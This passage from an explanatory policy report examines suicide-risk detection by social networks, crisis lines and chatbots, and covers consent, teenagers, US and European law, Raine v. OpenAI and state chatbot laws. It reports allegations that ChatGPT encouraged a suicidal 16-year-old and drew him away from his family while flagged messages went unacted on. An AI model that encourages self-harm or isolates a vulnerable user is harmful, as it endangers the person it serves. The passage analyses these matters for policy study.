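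Some people have nobody they could safely name as a contact. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) found that some LGBTQ+ people valued chatbots because they had not yet told others about their identity. These people would also be hurt most if a company revealed what they had said. Even an alert that doesn't quote the conversation can lead a relative to ask questions they are not ready to answer.

Not naming a contact doesn't show that someone would refuse help. A company still has to decide what to do, and it should probably start with the mildest response that could work.

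Services could also ask for advance consent to data reuse. A company could ask new users, separately from its terms of service, whether it may use conversations about their mental health for research or training, with "no" as the default. Most people first contact a crisis line during a crisis, so the line would have to ask them afterwards.

### Children and teenagers

The autonomy argument against intervening is weaker for children, because adults have a duty to protect them from their own decisions. The need to intervene is also great. Halsband and Heinrichs note that suicide was the fourth leading cause of death worldwide among people aged 15 to 29 in 2019, and that young people often express suicidal thoughts online instead of to a doctor.

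Consent to talk to a counsellor is separate from consent to monitoring or data reuse. If 14-year-olds needed a parent's permission to text a crisis line, those in trouble at home could not use it. The preamble to the GDPR states that counselling services offered directly to a child should not need a parent's consent. English law takes a similar approach to medical treatment. In the Gillick case of 1985, the House of Lords ruled that children under 16 can consent if they understand enough about what is involved.

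Neither a child nor their parents can easily consent to data reuse. A 14-year-old may understand what a counsellor does but not what it means to license a transcript or train a model on it. A service can't ask the parents without telling them that their child sought help. The safest rule would be to keep children's conversations out of commercial use altogether, allow research only with an ethics board's approval, and let people decide for themselves once they turn 18.

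Alerts to parents are easier to defend because they are meant to protect the child, and ChatGPT and Instagram send them only if the teenager's account is linked or supervised. But a teenager may not agree to that link freely if a parent is pressuring them. An alert can also go to the person the teenager is afraid of, so reviewers need a way to alert someone else when the conversation suggests abuse at home.

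There is little evidence of what young people would accept. Ma et al. and Varadarajan et al. surveyed only adults, and Ford et al. included nobody under 16. *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers* draws on interviews with young patients, but the interviews were about software that scores health records, not private messages or chats.

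## Who can hold these organisations to account?

In the United States, no single body oversees suicide-risk detection outside health care. Consumer regulators, state attorneys general and bereaved families have acted against some organisations, but nearly always after something has gone wrong. EU and UK regulators have wider powers over personal data, but they judge whether an organisation may use the data, not whether its software finds people in danger. Since late 2025, New York and California have required chatbot operators to respond to users who express suicidal thoughts, but neither state makes operators show how often their software is right.

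### Where the American rules stop

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (Marks, 2019) distinguishes medical suicide prediction, in which hospitals and researchers score patients' records, from social suicide prediction, in which companies and charities score what people write and do elsewhere. Strict rules cover medical prediction but almost none cover social prediction, even when both give the same result for the same person.

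HIPAA, the health privacy law, would bar a hospital that scored Nora as high-risk from passing her score to an advertiser, but it would not stop a social network from selling the same score, with her name attached, to a life insurer that wanted to charge people like her more. Facebook says it never uses its suicide predictions for advertising, but Marks pointed out that Facebook was only one of many companies making such predictions.

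Research ethics rules rarely apply to platforms either. Facebook's internal ethics board reviewed a project only when the company chose to consult it. The federal rules also define research as work meant to add to general knowledge, which is why Koko's founder thought its unpublished GPT-3 test was exempt. On that reading, a company can avoid review by not publishing its findings.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the maker's claims are important evidence of that intention. In 2021 Facebook added a notice saying its algorithms were "not intended to diagnose or treat" any condition, which is close to the wording of the legal definition. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, but a general-purpose assistant can probably stay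 outside the rules while its maker sells it for other purposes. One argument for leaving it outside them is that if every program that recognised distress needed the FDA's permission, some companies might drop their helpline prompts instead of testing them.

The FTC's cases are strongest when a company has broken a promise, as BetterHelp and Cerebral had. The main law it enforces generally covers only organisations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, which excludes most charities. In 2022, Brendan Carr asked the FTC to investigate how Crisis Text Line obtained consent. The agency had power over the company Loris, but perhaps not over Crisis Text Line, the charity that had collected the texts.

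Washington State's My Health My Data Act, whose main duties began on 31 March 2024, closes several of these gaps. It covers charities as well as companies, and it protects health conclusions that software draws from other information, which would include a suicide score. An organisation needs consent to collect or share such data beyond what it needs to provide the service the person asked for, and people can sue if it breaks the rules. Nevada's similar law took effect on the same day but doesn't let individuals sue. Even Washington's law might not have stopped the Loris licence, because it exempts properly de-identified data and the scrubbed transcripts may have met that standard.

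### Health data and "vital interests" in Europe

The GDPR and its UK version apply to any organisation that handles personal data, including hospitals, charities and chatbot companies. They prohibit the use of health data unless a listed exception applies, and a suicide-risk score almost certainly counts as health data.

One of the exceptions lets an organisation use health data to protect someone's "vital interests", which in practice means their life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This fits Nora's case poorly, because she is typing and a company could ask her. It fits even less well when software scans millions of posts by people in no danger. The exception is easier to defend at the last step, if a reviewer believes that someone has already begun an attempt and gives that person's address to the ambulance service.

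Samaritans cited vital interests to defend Radar, but the Information Commissioner's letter didn't address this argument. Facebook relied on the public interest instead, and the Irish regulator's doubts kept its full system out of the EU. UK law has a further condition that lets organisations use health data to protect people at risk when they can't reasonably get consent. This may partly explain why Facebook could introduce human review in the UK.

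Data protection regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, so large companies take them seriously. But scanning can be "necessary" to save lives only if it does save lives, and privacy regulators lack the clinical staff and outcome data to find out.

### What Marks and Celedonia proposed

Marks wanted companies to explain their methods, let users opt out and delete predictions about themselves, and keep those predictions from advertisers and other third parties. He preferred "soft-touch" responses, such as suggesting a counselling centre, to police visits. He also proposed that independent review boards approve the research and that independent committees monitor active programmes for safety and effectiveness, as they do for drug trials. Companies could adopt standards like HIPAA's voluntarily, or legislators could impose stricter ones.

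The monitoring committee is probably the most useful of these ideas, because it could examine error rates in confidence, which would address Facebook's worry that openness would help people evade the system. A committee would also have had some outcomes to examine, as Facebook's Emily Cain told Marks that first responders occasionally reported back on wellness checks, though they usually kept the outcomes confidential.

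The police would also have to answer for how they use a prediction. American officers normally need a warrant to enter a home, but they may enter without one if they reasonably believe that someone is about to come to harm. Marks argued that a prediction of unknown accuracy was too weak a basis for that belief.

Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues (2021), in *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems*, considered whether Facebook was like a teacher, who must report signs of child abuse. They thought Facebook had gone further than a teacher would, because it collected data on everyone and acted on its own assessment of their mental health, much as a clinician does. They wanted a panel of outside experts to review such systems before a company collected any sensitive data, and they wanted the company to ask users for informed consent and renew it over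 time.

They also took up the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea of treating platforms as "information fiduciaries". The law obliges a fiduciary, such as a doctor or a trustee, to put another person's interests first. A duty of care might require Facebook to prove that a competent third party had tested its software for safety and effectiveness. Duties of confidentiality and loyalty could require it to protect users' sensitive data and stop it from putting profit ahead of users' interests. If the same duties had applied to Crisis Text Line, its board would have had to explain how the Loris licence served the people who had texted.

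Mark Zuckerberg said in 2019 that the fiduciary idea was "intuitive" but asked who would decide what was in people's best interests. That is hard to decide in suicide-risk detection, since one user might want police sent to their home and another might dread it. *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan and David Pozen, argues that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests conflict with users' when the business earns its money from users' data.

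Requiring informed consent for scanning would, like advance consent, miss people who never expected a crisis. Ethics review is easier to defend, provided it is compulsory.

Celedonia and colleagues warned against letting software distract from human services. They cited Denmark, where clinics offering counselling, therapy and practical support to suicidal people were linked to long-term falls of 29% in deaths and 18% in non-fatal acts.

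### A therapist's duty and a company's

A doctor must keep a patient's confidences, but if the patient seems to be a danger to themselves or others, the doctor has to act. The Tarasoff ruling on therapists concerned danger to somebody else. When the danger is to the patient, American courts usually ask whether the clinician gave competent care. Competent care might mean calling the family, arranging a hospital bed or seeing the patient again the next day.

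A Californian case about counsellors without a clinical licence may be a closer match for a chatbot. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the parents of a young man who died by suicide sued the pastors who counselled him. The California Supreme Court ruled that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. It worried that such a duty would deter people from seeking help, because they might fear, as many 988 callers do, that what they said would put them in a psychiatric hospital.

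The court in Nally was protecting voluntary, unpaid counselling, whereas OpenAI runs a business and has a written record of everything the user said and software to search it. These differences weaken the argument OpenAI could make that ChatGPT is more like a pastor than a psychiatrist because it holds no licence and offers no treatment. No professional body can strike off a chatbot for ignoring a clear danger, as it can a therapist.

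### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI, the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They argue that ChatGPT encouraged their son and drew him away from his family.

According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. The family says OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them for human review but chose not to, although its software already refused requests for copyrighted text.

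These are allegations, and the figures can be interpreted in more than one way. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less. A photograph Adam sent on the night he died scored 0% for self-harm risk, so the software missed the most urgent sign. That suggests OpenAI's detection was poor, but it makes it harder to argue that the company ignored an alarm that night. The family attributes the 0% score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. If the family's lawyers ran the chats through it afterwards, the scores show what OpenAI could have known, which may not be what it knew at the time.

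OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its answer, the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. The claim about his earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant to what caused his death, which is often hard to establish after a suicide. The referrals help the company less than they seem to, because they suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger.

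The family is seeking damages and a court order requiring age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Refusing to discuss methods is easy to justify, but ending the conversation could leave someone alone in a crisis, and it goes against what chatbot users told Varadarajan and colleagues they wanted.

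### How courts have ruled so far

No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI was legally responsible for a user's death. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 California lawsuits for joint handling and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) includes the Raines' case.

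The early rulings elsewhere have mostly favoured the people suing. In April, the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, in which the plaintiffs say ChatGPT played a part (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The same month, another judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked for several weeks while his former girlfriend's case went ahead (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). That order shows that a court can act quickly when an identifiable person asks for protection, but a suicidal user is unlikely to ask a judge for it.

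Companies have also argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's replies as speech. In an earlier suit against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, the judge rejected that defence at an early stage and let most of the claims proceed. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never reached trial. In a similar dispute in another federal court, a widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University argues that free speech doesn't protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

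*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, explains that most of the suits combine old legal theories. To prove negligence, the family has to show that the company was careless. Under strict product liability, the company can be liable even if it took care, but the family has to show that the product was defective, for example because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The product liability claim lets families avoid the question in *Nally*, because they are accusing OpenAI of selling something dangerous, and a seller can be liable for that without any duty to rescue strangers.

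In October 2026 the legal campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) lists wrongful death and invasion of privacy among the claims across the three cases. OpenAI therefore faces complaints that it did too little with what users told it and that it intruded on their privacy. Both could be true, since a company can use a conversation for its own purposes and still fail to act on the danger in it.

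### Does looking create a duty to act?

Families' lawyers are using OpenAI's safety flags as evidence of what the company knew. A company that never scanned its users' conversations would have no such records, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against scanning. Seeborg's ruling adds to that reason. He explained that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that these may differ between harm to others and self-harm.

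The Tumbler Ridge shooting has led to similar claims. Edelson (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines, alleges in other lawsuits that OpenAI knew about the shooting eight months in advance and chose not to tell the police. That goes further than the public facts. Reviewers saw a worrying account and judged that it showed no credible and imminent plan. Nobody could have made the allegation if OpenAI had never reviewed the account.

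Refusing to look for suicide risk would not protect an AI company very well, though. A court can ask what a careful company should have known, and OpenAI's published estimate shows that it knows how common suicidal conversations are. A claim that the product was defective doesn't depend on whether the company flagged a conversation. An assistant also has to process every message in order to reply, so its maker can't plausibly claim to be a bystander who didn't notice.

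The law could also push companies too far in the other direction. Marks noted that doctors may follow a suicide prediction they doubt, because they could face a malpractice claim if they overrode it and the patient died. In the earlier worked example, reviewers dismissed nine true alarms and about 9,500 false ones. Suppose the company could be sued over those nine people but not over mistaken police visits. Dismissing no alarms would then be safest for the company, though not for its users, and police would make about 9,500 extra visits to reach nine more people.

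A sensible duty would therefore have to account for both kinds of mistake. A court could ask whether the company had a reasonable process for checking flags and choosing a response, as it would with a clinician, and not only whether someone died after being flagged.

### The new chatbot laws

State legislatures have begun to make detection compulsory. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Anyone who offers one must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write and refer those users to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

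California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and to publish details of the protocol. People harmed because an operator broke the law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

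From 1 July 2027, Californian operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They will have to say how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports can't contain users' personal information, and the office will publish the data.

This is the first American requirement of its kind to cover chatbots, but the number it requires has the same weakness as Facebook's counts of wellness checks. Two companies could each report 100,000 referrals even if 90,000 of the referred users had expressed suicidal thoughts at one company and only 10,000 at the other. Neither report would show how many suicidal users the software missed, and a company could raise its total by showing a helpline number to everyone.

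The reach of these laws is also uncertain. California's covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which probably includes ChatGPT. New York's excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't cover ChatGPT. Neither state requires a company to alert anyone other than the user, and neither limits how long the company may keep the record of a suicidal conversation or what else it may do with it.

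Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In Australia, industry codes that have applied since March 2026 require AI companion services to protect children from material about suicide and self-harm.

### Regulators turn to the chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It asked about harm to children and teenagers, how the companies make money from engagement, and what they do with personal information from conversations. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone, and it does not appear to have published its findings.

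In a more pointed inquiry in 2026, the FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena can force a company to hand over the kind of internal records that Facebook refused to give reporters, though it is not a finding against the company.

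The states have moved faster. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in the spring (Faegre Drinker, *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments*, 2026) and sued the company in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and others by saying ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

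Because the states are suing over deception, they do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. For the same reason, they might have had a weaker case against a company that advertised the same product more modestly.

### Who could have acted in each case

The cases in the earlier sections differ most in who held the information that would have revealed a problem:

| Case | Who decided | Who could have known | Who could act | What they did |
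|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | The charity | Twitter users, from the launch | The ICO | Judged it unlikely to have complied with the law, six weeks after the charity suspended it |
| Facebook's detection in the US | Facebook | Facebook, which kept its error rates private | The FTC and FDA, within narrow limits | Announced no action |
| Facebook's detection in the EU | Facebook | Ireland's regulator, once Facebook described its plan | Ireland's regulator | Questioned the plan before it started |
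| Crisis Text Line and Loris | The charity's board and chief executive | The board, Loris and some staff and volunteers | The FTC, at least over Loris | Announced no investigation or penalty |
| Tracking code on crisis-line websites | Local centres, some of them unknowingly | Meta, and anyone who inspected the pages | Vibrant, which runs the 988 network | Did not require centres to report on their advertising |
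| BetterHelp and Cerebral | The companies | The advertising platforms, and later journalists | The FTC | Required payments and restricted data sharing |
| Shout's research sharing | The charity | Its research partners | The ICO | Announced no action |
| Koko's GPT-3 test | Koko | Koko | No outside body had to review it | Not applicable |
| Suicidal users of ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI, and families who later read the chats | Courts, state attorneys general and the FTC | Lawsuits and inquiries are still open |
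| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI | OpenAI, eight months before the shooting | Canadian ministers and the courts | Ministers obtained promises of change, and lawsuits have followed |
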